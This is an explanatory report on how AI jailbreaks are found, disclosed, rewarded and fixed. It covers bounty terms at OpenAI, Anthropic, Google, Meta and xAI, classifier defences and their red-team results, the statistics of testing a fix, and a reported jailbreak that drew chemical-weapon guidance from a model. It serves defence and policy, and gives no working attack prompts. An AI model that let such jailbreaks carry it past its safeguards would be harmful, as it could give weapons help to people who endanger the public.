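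People can also alter the weights to undo safety training. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told The New York Times that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone". *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports a CAISI evaluation that put one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The newsletter argues that disclosure schemes must now account for altered copies that nobody controls. A private report about such a model is still useful to companies that host it, since they can add their own classifiers, and the developer can use the report to improve the next release. But the jailbreak will still work on every old copy when the embargo ends.

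The developer of a hosted model can replace the old version for everyone, but the new version may not include the fix. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) explains that a developer has to repeat its jailbreak tests and retune its defences for every new configuration. A configuration includes the model's weights, its standing instructions and any other material it receives with a request. There are now so many configurations that testing each one fully is impractical. The paper proposes estimating a new model's weaknesses from a small set of questions and the known results of similar models. This would help a developer decide where to look first, but an estimate of general weakness cannot confirm that a particular jailbreak is still blocked.

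Whether a repair survives a change of model depends partly on where the developer made it. If the developer trained the model to fix the flaw, the next model needs the same training or something equivalent. A separate classifier can often stay in place when the model behind it changes. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage is a probe that reads the internal signals of the model it protects, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A different model has different internal signals, so Anthropic would need to train another probe for it. The second stage is a separate model that reads the conversation as text, so it would be easier to carry over.

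### Can a few examples block a whole class?

Google argues that quick repairs are the wrong approach to jailbreaks. It excludes jailbreaks from its bounty scheme for AI flaws, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports, and asks users to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), both Google executives, explain that this feedback records details, such as the model's version, that Google's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a fix need not take so long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

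Peng and colleagues tested a method of this kind. They took six known attack strategies and gave their defences one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the researchers used these to train a classifier that checks incoming requests. Averaged over three models, the classifier cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies by 99.6 per cent. Against altered versions of those strategies, which it had not seen, the reduction was 93.6 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the imitations, the same classifier let through 12 per cent of attacks, compared with about 1.3 per cent when trained on the full 1,000 per example.

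This is good evidence for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view, but the researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance. A real attacker can keep changing an attack until it gets past the new classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks around it, and that other defences have failed publicly within hours of release. They also say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, so that the developer has time to react, but that it may be inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause great harm. The chemical and biological jailbreaks that worry Barton-Cooper and Gleave most are of this second kind.

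In later work, Cunningham and colleagues found two families of attack that got past Anthropic's existing classifiers. They redesigned the system so that one classifier reads each reply together with the request that produced it, and then, in stages, made the system cheaper to run. Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight dangerous questions. A high-risk flaw was an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

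| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| Request and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because so few flaws were found. If the 14 flaws in the old and final versions had been distributed at random, in proportion to the number of attempts on each, the final version would have had one or none of them about 15 per cent of the time. In the two-stage version, the testers found no jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in enough detail. Experts outside the bounty programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

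All of Cunningham's team and two of Peng's co-authors worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its kind of safeguard works. Google has an interest in the opposite conclusion because it has chosen not to run a bounty for jailbreaks. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different fixes. A developer can probably block a reported jailbreak and many of its variants quickly. Removing the weakness that makes jailbreaks possible is long-term work that nobody has finished. Google's argument explains why a report may not lead to a permanent fix, but it doesn't justify delaying a temporary block.

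How long a quick fix takes is uncertain, because Peng and colleagues did not time a real release. Product flaws can be fixed within days. SecurityWeek describes one in a ChatGPT agent product that the security company Zenity reported on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed on 8 June. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week and more than a dozen reports. Some reports led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to more classifier training. OpenAI has since automated part of this cycle for prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for new exploits in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can patch them before criminals use them.

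### How many clean tests are enough?

A jailbreak that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 2 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that its safeguard stops 98 per cent of attempts, even though a patient attacker would probably get through.

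The classifier that Peng and colleagues tested let through about 1.3 per cent of attacks. If every attempt had that chance of success, there would be a 73 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed. The true figure may differ, because 1.3 per cent is an average over attacks of very different strength.

Testers have to infer a jailbreak's success rate from their results. Suppose a developer runs 300 independent tests of a jailbreak after a repair and none succeeds. The success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate reasonably consistent with this result is the p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p of about 1 per cent. (When no test succeeds, 3 divided by the number of tests is a good approximation.) At a 1 per cent success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of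 at least one success.

| Independent tests, all clean | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

Hanne ran only 20 tests. A developer can automate thousands, but a finder who tries this may hit usage limits or be banned. However many tests a jailbreak fails, it might still work occasionally, so testing could never confirm that a developer had met the White House's demand for unbreakable safeguards.

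The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent, and it is easy to run tests that aren't. If a filter blocks Hanne's exact messages once, it will block them every time, so the developer learns no more from 300 repetitions than from one. To learn anything about the jailbreak as a whole, the developer has to vary the wording and the forbidden request. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like those it tried. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage version succeeded because they did something the paid testers had not.

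### What "resolved" could honestly state

A developer that closes a report as "resolved" could mean that it has blocked one set of messages, made a class of attacks succeed less often, or removed the cause. For conventional software, the word means that the cause has been removed, which is what AI developers can claim least often. This ambiguity is another reason finders can sometimes reproduce "resolved" flaws.

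A more useful notice would give the date, the model version and how the testers accessed it. It would also describe the kind of repair the developer made, how many attacks it tested, how much they varied and how many worked. In reply to Hanne's report, the developer might write that a new classifier had gone live on the website and for business customers, that her original messages no longer worked, and that 3 of 300 reworded versions did. She could then work out that an attacker with 100 reworded attempts would still have about a 63 per cent chance of success, which is why the developer should describe the flaw as "mitigated".

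If all 300 reworded versions had failed, the developer could say that the success rate for attacks of this kind was probably below 1 per cent on the model tested, but not that the jailbreak was gone. The notice should also commit the developer to running the same tests on the next model, since the result applies only to the current one.

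## Where can a finder report an AI flaw?

A report can lead to a fix only if it reaches the staff who work on the safeguards. Someone who finds a login error in an AI product can usually report it to a bounty scheme or a security team. But most bounty schemes refuse jailbreak reports like that of Hanne, the hypothetical chemist.

The table shows where five developers want each kind of report to go. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own rules, while most of the entries for the other three companies come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The dates show when each entry was current.

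| Developer | Conventional security flaws | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public bounty on Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne (November 2025) | Web form (November 2025); occasional private bounties for certain harms (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | Public bounty on HackerOne (June 2026) | Email (June 2026); private bounty (May 2026); open programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 (August 2026) |
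| Google | Bounty for AI flaws (2025) | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products (August 2026) |
| Meta | Security programme (August 2026) | Outside the security programme (August 2026) |
| SpaceXAI | Bounty (August 2026) | Email (August 2026) |

If Hanne had jailbroken an OpenAI model, she would have to fill in the web form or wait for a private bounty on chemistry and apply to join it. At Anthropic she could send an email, but the company's pages give two different addresses. Its bounty rules of June 2026 direct jailbreaks to "modelbugbounty", while its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and a June 2026 list of its voluntary commitments give "usersafety". She could also apply to Anthropic's private bounty, although the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires a confidentiality agreement to join. Anthropic's open programme on HackerOne would not help her, because it accepts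 only cyber jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, but most finders have no such contacts. Even Gleave, whose organisation tests models for developers, says that the companies alone decide when to update their safeguards and never guarantee that they will act on a report.

### Why security schemes exclude jailbreaks

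OpenAI says in its bounty rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Addressing them often takes substantial research, so it wants finders to report them to its researchers through the form. Google gives a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks from its own scheme.

Another reason is probably the volume of reports. OpenAI excludes reports of getting a model to say bad things to the user or pretend to run code. Anyone can do either in a few minutes, so a public scheme that paid for them would attract many worthless reports.

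These reasons do not fully explain which flaws OpenAI accepts. OpenAI (2026) has since opened a second public scheme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injection if the attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time, but it still excludes jailbreaks. Yet prompt injection, like jailbreaking, is not a discrete bug, and David C of the NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent it.

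A more likely difference is that OpenAI can check the damage from prompt injection more easily. A tester can see that an agent has leaked a user's data and count how often it happens. With a jailbreak like Hanne's, a chemist has to judge whether the model's answer would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for some jailbreaks in their private schemes, so they evidently find such reports useful.

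When a flaw is excluded, its finder loses more than the chance of payment. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but its policy does not cover jailbreaks. Under the same policy, OpenAI does not enter jailbreaks in the CVE catalogue, and it generally does not reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers either. Outsiders therefore cannot use the catalogue to check whether OpenAI has fixed a particular jailbreak.

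### What a feedback button can carry

Google's feedback buttons work best for ordinary mistakes. A parent who gets a wrong drug dose from a chat model can report it in seconds, and Google could learn from many such reports which mistakes are common.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried using Google's feedback buttons to report a serious jailbreak. After clicking "thumbs down", a user can label the answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or report that the model took a harmful action. Google does not acknowledge the report, and the user cannot track it. Google also has a form for reporting content that is illegal in the user's country, but warns that submitting it does not guarantee action.

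Both routes are for reporting particular answers, and neither lets a finder describe the method that produced them. The most useful things Hanne could report are how often her messages worked and that they might work on other models. She would also want to agree on an embargo and test the fix, but she cannot do either if nobody replies.

Email at least lets a finder describe the method in full, but Longpre and Appel consider an email address inadequate. They want developers to provide an interface where finders can remain anonymous and stay in contact with the staff reproducing and fixing the flaw. It would also help developers sort their reports.

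The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose panel of outside experts grades developers' safety practices, looked at disclosure and bug bounties for its Summer 2026 Safety Index. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in one category, Risk Assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. A C+ means "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it misbehave.

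These grades are too broad to rank reporting channels. Google DeepMind received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google takes jailbreak reports only through its product forms and the other two run bounties for jailbreaks.

### A report to xAI and a report to OpenAI

SpaceXAI excludes "model issues" from its bug bounty and asks finders to email them to its safety team. Barton-Cooper emailed the team his universal jailbreak in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. The screenshots included redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply.

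Staff may have read the report and changed the safeguards without telling him. He and Gleave suspect that developers stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. That fear is a plausible motive, but they have no direct evidence that it influenced xAI. Silence would also give a developer little protection, since the finder keeps a dated copy of the report and could produce it in court.

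Hacktron, a small security company, had a very different experience with OpenAI in July 2026. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, three of its researchers in India found a flaw in Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's community forum, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The model could not exploit the flaw. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the researchers could get into the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees.

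The attack also relied on a weakness in OpenAI's own login system and gave the researchers access to an internal code repository (The Hacker News, 2026). They submitted a harmless proposed change to the code as proof, then stopped and reported what they had done. They wanted to help OpenAI and hoped to gain access to one of its cybersecurity models with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI fixed its side of the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid a $6,500 bounty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. OpenAI told CBS News that it had narrowed the permissions of the tokens that sign users in to the forum and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Hacktron published its account on 13 September, about seven weeks after the break-in, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

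The kind of flaw explains part of the difference. OpenAI could revoke tokens at once, but xAI would have had to block a jailbreak that worked across many requests. OpenAI also had its own code and its employees' accounts to protect, while the people most at risk from Barton-Cooper's jailbreak were outside xAI. Still, xAI could have acknowledged his report long before it had a fix.

Hacktron's researchers also appear to have broken OpenAI's published rules. The November 2025 version allows finders to test only systems the scheme covers and to use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises more. The Hacker News reports that the forum was outside the scheme, and the researchers entered other people's accounts. OpenAI thanked and paid them anyway, but other finders cannot count on the same treatment.

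Companies can reduce this uncertainty by extending their schemes to the outside software they depend on. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* links to a report that Microsoft has expanded its bounty to third-party code. By contrast, SecurityWeek reports that Google has temporarily stopped accepting submissions about product vulnerabilities through its open-source software bounty.

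### When the developer is the finder

OpenAI and Anthropic now use their models to look for flaws in other people's software, so they too are finders waiting for somebody else's fix. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced the company's rules for reporting such flaws, on the grounds that coordinated disclosure will become necessary as AI systems grow more capable.

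| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When an outsider may publish a flaw in the developer's product | When OpenAI authorises it, with the aim of doing so within 90 days of the report (November 2025) | At a time coordinated with Anthropic (June 2026) |
| When the developer may publish a flaw in someone else's software | No fixed date, and in some cases without the vendor's consent (September 2025) | After 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws or 45 for others, or after a patch (May 2026) |

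OpenAI gives itself more freedom when disclosing flaws than it gives to finders. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it to publish a flaw without the vendor's consent if the vendor is unreachable, seems unlikely to act or has not been diligent. It may also take the flaw to a coordinator or a government agency. When OpenAI reports a flaw to another company, it generally stays out of that company's bounty scheme and so avoids the scheme's conditions. Someone who reports a flaw to OpenAI must keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises publication. The 90 days are only a target, and the rules do not entitle the finder to publish if they pass without a fix.

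Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets targets that give vendors less time than CERT/CC does for the most serious flaws. Anthropic allows exceptions for compelling security reasons and tries to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), outside security firms help triage Claude's findings and notify the maintainers. This partly addresses the risk that AI tools will overwhelm volunteers with unchecked reports.

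A developer has a good reason to want more control over the disclosure of jailbreaks, since publishing one helps attackers but not their potential victims. That reason does not apply to every flaw in OpenAI's products. If OpenAI had left its login weakness open for months, customers who knew about it could have disconnected their email from ChatGPT. OpenAI would want the right to warn customers if the flaw were in another company's product.

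At Google, a user who reports a jailbreak through a feedback button gets no deadline comparable to Project Zero's.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

Hanne probably broke the developer's rules when she repeatedly asked for forbidden help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Longpre and Appel add that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws. The developer could close Hanne's account, which would also stop her from checking the fix, or sue her for breach of contract.

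Finders may also face prosecution under computer-misuse law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, punishes access to a computer without authorisation, so a finder's legal position depends partly on what the company has allowed. Hacktron's researchers took over other people's accounts, which would be serious without permission. The case against Hanne would be much weaker because she only typed messages into her own account, but she might still need a lawyer to confirm that.

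In March 2024, Longpre and other researchers published an open letter asking AI developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue finders or close their accounts over good-faith research. Longpre and Appel renewed the call a year later, alongside a paper with 34 authors that offers wording developers can adopt. Developers who adopt it would promise not to take legal action without evidence that the finder had broken their research rules.

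Developers have adopted parts of this. By November 2025 OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to research on model issues, including jailbreaks, even though its bounty does not accept them. This partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's concern that finders may lose legal protection when a security scheme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI based its policy on a widely used template, in which a company treats research that follows its rules as authorised under anti-hacking laws and promises not to sue over accidental violations.

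Anthropic generally presumes that finders who follow its bounty rules are acting in good faith, but it reserves the final decision. HackerOne lists a standard safe harbour and a separate one for AI research. In May 2026 its record for Anthropic's older reporting programme listed the standard version as adopted and had no entry for the AI version. The programme had already closed to new reports, so the missing entry may mean only that nobody had updated the record.

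A developer's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, requires anyone testing the connections between its agents and outside services to obey those services' terms as well. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has urged the US Justice Department to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research. HackerOne has also supported a copyright exemption for such work. The Justice Department's protection would matter most to people who test models for bias or false answers, because prosecutors might not regard that as security research.

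OpenAI's safe harbour also has conditions that conflict with the way Project Zero works. Reports must be "unconditional", and OpenAI withholds protection from anyone who uses threats or other pressure to get a response, a rule presumably aimed at extortion. But a finder who says she will publish in 90 days, whether or not the flaw is fixed, cannot be sure that OpenAI won't treat the deadline as a threat. Even if it doesn't, publishing without authorisation would break the confidentiality rule. To be sure of legal protection, she has to give up the deadline and let OpenAI decide when the public learns that a promised fix is late.

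## What do jailbreak bounties pay for, and what do they forbid?

A jailbreak bounty pays people to get past a developer's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI run private bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, which require participants to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement before starting. As recently as August 2024, when Anthropic announced a jailbreak bounty, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic, however, said it had already been paying an invited group to find safety problems in its released models, and that the new bounty would test safeguards it had not yet released.

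### From application to payment

Those safeguards were "constitutional classifiers", which Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), about 800 people applied to join the bounty. A Claude model scored most applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, including academics, contractors who test models for a living, and newcomers.

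Participants received access to the guarded model, a description of its safeguards and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. Sharma and colleagues required all ten because a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be of little use to an untrained person who wanted to make a weapon. That person would need detailed answers to many different questions and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

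To grade the answers, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer the same questions and listed the points its answers usually contained. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

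Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay for partial successes. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model of why these matter less. In it, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer to each step of a project and otherwise gets a partial one. If only detailed answers were useful, the chance of getting all of them for a ten-step project would be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6 per cent. But the model treats the steps as independent. An attacker who can switch jailbreaks or look up the missing steps elsewhere would do much better, and a trained chemist might need help with only one step.

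### What Anthropic's testers found

In the first bounty, 183 of the 405 people invited were active. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants worked for 4,720 hours over two months. They sent in 113 reports. Nine reports got more than six of the ten questions answered in enough detail, but none got all ten. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in a survey about working hours. The rest averages roughly $20 an hour.

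This system was unusually hard to break because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for Anthropic to have sold it in that form. Many of the best-scoring answers contained the expected terms but no usable instructions, so Sharma and colleagues think participants had mostly beaten the scoring rather than the safeguards. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let the model send up to 128 more tokens (around 100 words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count it against the classifiers, though an attacker could still have used the error.

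Anthropic then opened a test to everyone for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Exactly 339 people also passed the first question, so the count seems to exclude anyone who didn't. Four participants answered all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case and the other two did not qualify. It had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions. It chose to reward all four participants, paying $55,000 in total, and published their names.

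The public challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally have updated them after seeing successful attacks.

In May 2025, Anthropic's next private bounty offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). This time participants probably succeeded. The old system that Cunningham and colleagues tested also guarded that model, and four of the 13 high-risk flaws in it produced answers to all eight questions. The finders estimated that each of those four took 27 hours to find, on average. At that rate, the maximum reward comes to more than $900 an hour, which helps explain why people enter a contest that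 pays most of them badly.

In later rounds Anthropic raised the maximum to $35,000, paid more for especially detailed answers and cut the rewards for narrower attacks. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on. The bounty is now permanent. Under the March 2026 terms, Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak but tests them only on biological questions, so Hanne's chemistry jailbreak would qualify only if it worked on those too.

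### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests since July 2025. The table gives the terms from its July and August 2025 announcements, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and the permanent scheme it announced in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Round | Questions | Main rewards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several jailbreaks |
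| GPT-5, August 2025 | Ten, biology and chemistry | The same |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five, biology | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 onwards | A set biology challenge | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |

In the first three rounds, the top prize went to a single prompt that got every question answered in a fresh conversation. Hanne's jailbreak takes a series of messages, so it would not have qualified. From the GPT-5 round onwards, the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. That condition is reasonable, since OpenAI can ban a user whose messages are flagged, but it means a jailbreak could get dangerous answers out of the model and still not win.

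The GPT-5.5 round covered the model only in Codex Desktop, and testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Only the first universal jailbreak had a guaranteed reward. OpenAI could choose to pay a smaller award for a different one found later, even if it was just as dangerous. Anthropic pays for every new one, which gives finders a better reason to report what they have.

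OpenAI doubled the reward in July 2026, for GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6. Its announcement does not include the number of participants, winners or payments from the earlier rounds. The company may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded, or because somebody had and it wanted more reports. Outsiders cannot tell which, and participants are not allowed to say.

### What it means when nobody wins

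A bounty without a winner shows that a certain group of people failed to break a certain system in the time they had. It is weaker evidence than it may seem that others would fail too. In Anthropic's public challenge, testers found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If such discoveries came at random at that rate, there would still have been about a 28 per cent chance of finding none in the 4,720 hours of the first bounty. This is only a rough guide, because the two systems were not equally strict, but it shows that a contest can easily fail to break a breakable system.

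Different testers also find different flaws, as the outside experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system showed. Government testers from CAISI and AISI built automated tools that, according to Anthropic, turned a weaker jailbreak of its safeguards into an effective universal one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that same August that somebody had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from the same model.

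The people a developer most wants to hear from may not enter, because someone who plans to use or sell a jailbreak has no reason to give it to the developer. Anthropic's report on its safeguards says that, besides running the bounty, the company contracts with firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. People who do enter may stop early. In the first bounty, an answer earned its reward if it had half the detail of an answer from an unguarded model, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks if they had been paid to continue.

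A contest also tests only the system that participants can reach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A participant attacking a model with its classifiers switched on could not have discovered this.

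Failed attempts are more informative when testers try the same methods on several systems. The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 using the same methods. This is good evidence that the last two are harder to break, but not that they are safe. The time needed to find a flaw could also be a useful measure, but there are too few cases so far. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the one jailbreak that got all eight answers from the second system took 100 hours to find, while the only high-risk flaw in the final system took 30.

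### What participants may not say

Participants in Anthropic's bounty may tell others that the program exists and that they are in it. Without permission, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 round are at least as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither company's published terms specify when the duty of confidentiality ends. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share and publish whatever participants send it.

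Suppose Hanne's jailbreak also works on biology questions, and she joins Anthropic's bounty and reports it. If Anthropic fixes the flaw, she is allowed to say that she took part but apparently not that she found anything. She cannot publish even a general account of the problem or say how long the fix took. Anthropic named the winners of its public challenge, and it can give her permission to disclose more, but it doesn't have to. If it refuses, other researchers cannot learn from her work or check later models for the same weakness.

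The agreement does more harm to the public if the flaw remains, because Hanne has agreed not to publish it or take it to a coordinator. Her free test access would let her confirm every week that the jailbreak still worked, but she could tell only Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the agreements also stop finders from informing governments. The terms apply even to reports that earn nothing. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, some commenters on Hacker News complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their submission.

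If the jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, Hanne may need Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous, but Anthropic's ban on disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme seems to apply. Until she has consent, the competitor's users can keep getting answers that Anthropic has learned to block. A finder who suspects that a jailbreak affects several models would do better to report it to all the developers before signing anything, at the risk of losing the reward.

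Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 has none of these restrictions. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants sign no confidentiality agreement, may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. But Anthropic does not pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to pressure from the US government after Fable 5's launch rather than to any difference in danger, though Anthropic may also consider biological weapons the greater risk.

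### Is the secrecy justified?

In its terms, Anthropic says only that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, but there are stronger reasons for it. A universal jailbreak makes a guarded model behave almost like an unguarded one, and the model's answers may be dangerous to publish. Even a "resolved" jailbreak could help an attacker devise a variant, or might still work on another company's model. If the test questions became public, attackers would learn which information the developer considers most useful for making a weapon.

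These are good reasons to keep prompts, answers and questions secret, in some cases permanently, but weaker reasons to hide that a model had a flaw and that the developer took four months to deal with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is needed, but think current agreements do more to protect developers' reputations than the public. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when the organisation may not pay.

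Their alternative is to keep only some of the information confidential. The agreement would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Under these terms, Hanne could warn the competitor at once and later publish the kind of help the model gave and the dates of her report and the fix.

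Anthropic's own publications suggest that it can manage the risk that even a general description could give a skilled attacker somewhere to start. Sharma and colleagues describe the kinds of attack that got past the classifiers, as do Cunningham and colleagues, and Sharma's team also prints extracts from dangerous answers with key details blacked out. If Anthropic can safely publish that much, participants could probably publish less detailed accounts, perhaps after the company had checked them for dangerous material.

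The harder case is a flaw that is still unfixed when the period ends, because attackers would learn from the announcement that a working jailbreak exists. But AISI has already said publicly that it found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, so another announcement that left out the method would give attackers little they could not have assumed.

### The same dispute over software

Software companies argued over bounty terms before AI companies did. Longpre and colleagues write that thousands of organisations now run disclosure or bounty programmes, and that some of the bounties are private and require silence in return for payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast these with the older practice, in which finders accepted an embargo of a few months but could still share the flaw privately with other affected companies. They cite legal scholars who have documented that the spread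 of confidentiality agreements in bug bounties has begun to erode that practice.

This research supports the claim that bounty contracts have moved away from publication, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how many findings have stayed secret as a result. The number would be hard to obtain because the agreements also stop finders from saying what they have withheld. Signing may lead some finders to publish less, though the money may also lead others to report flaws they would never have looked for otherwise.

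HackerOne hosts Anthropic's private bounty, yet two of its employees, Cohen and Sherrets, want AI developers to adopt the "default to disclosure" approach of software companies' open reporting schemes. The two positions are compatible if anyone who dislikes a private bounty's terms can report the flaw another way.

People who find software flaws can often turn down a private bounty, report to the vendor directly and set a deadline for publishing, as Project Zero does. Someone with a biology jailbreak has worse options. Since May 2025 Anthropic has accepted public reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people come across on social media and forums, and it takes other reports by email, but it offers rewards only through its bounty. Neither company offers a finder both payment and the right to publish.

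## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

The severity of a jailbreak can affect the finder's reward, the speed of the repair and the length of the embargo. Developers usually judge severity themselves. In June 2026 the US government made its own judgment about the severity of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models for more than two weeks.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

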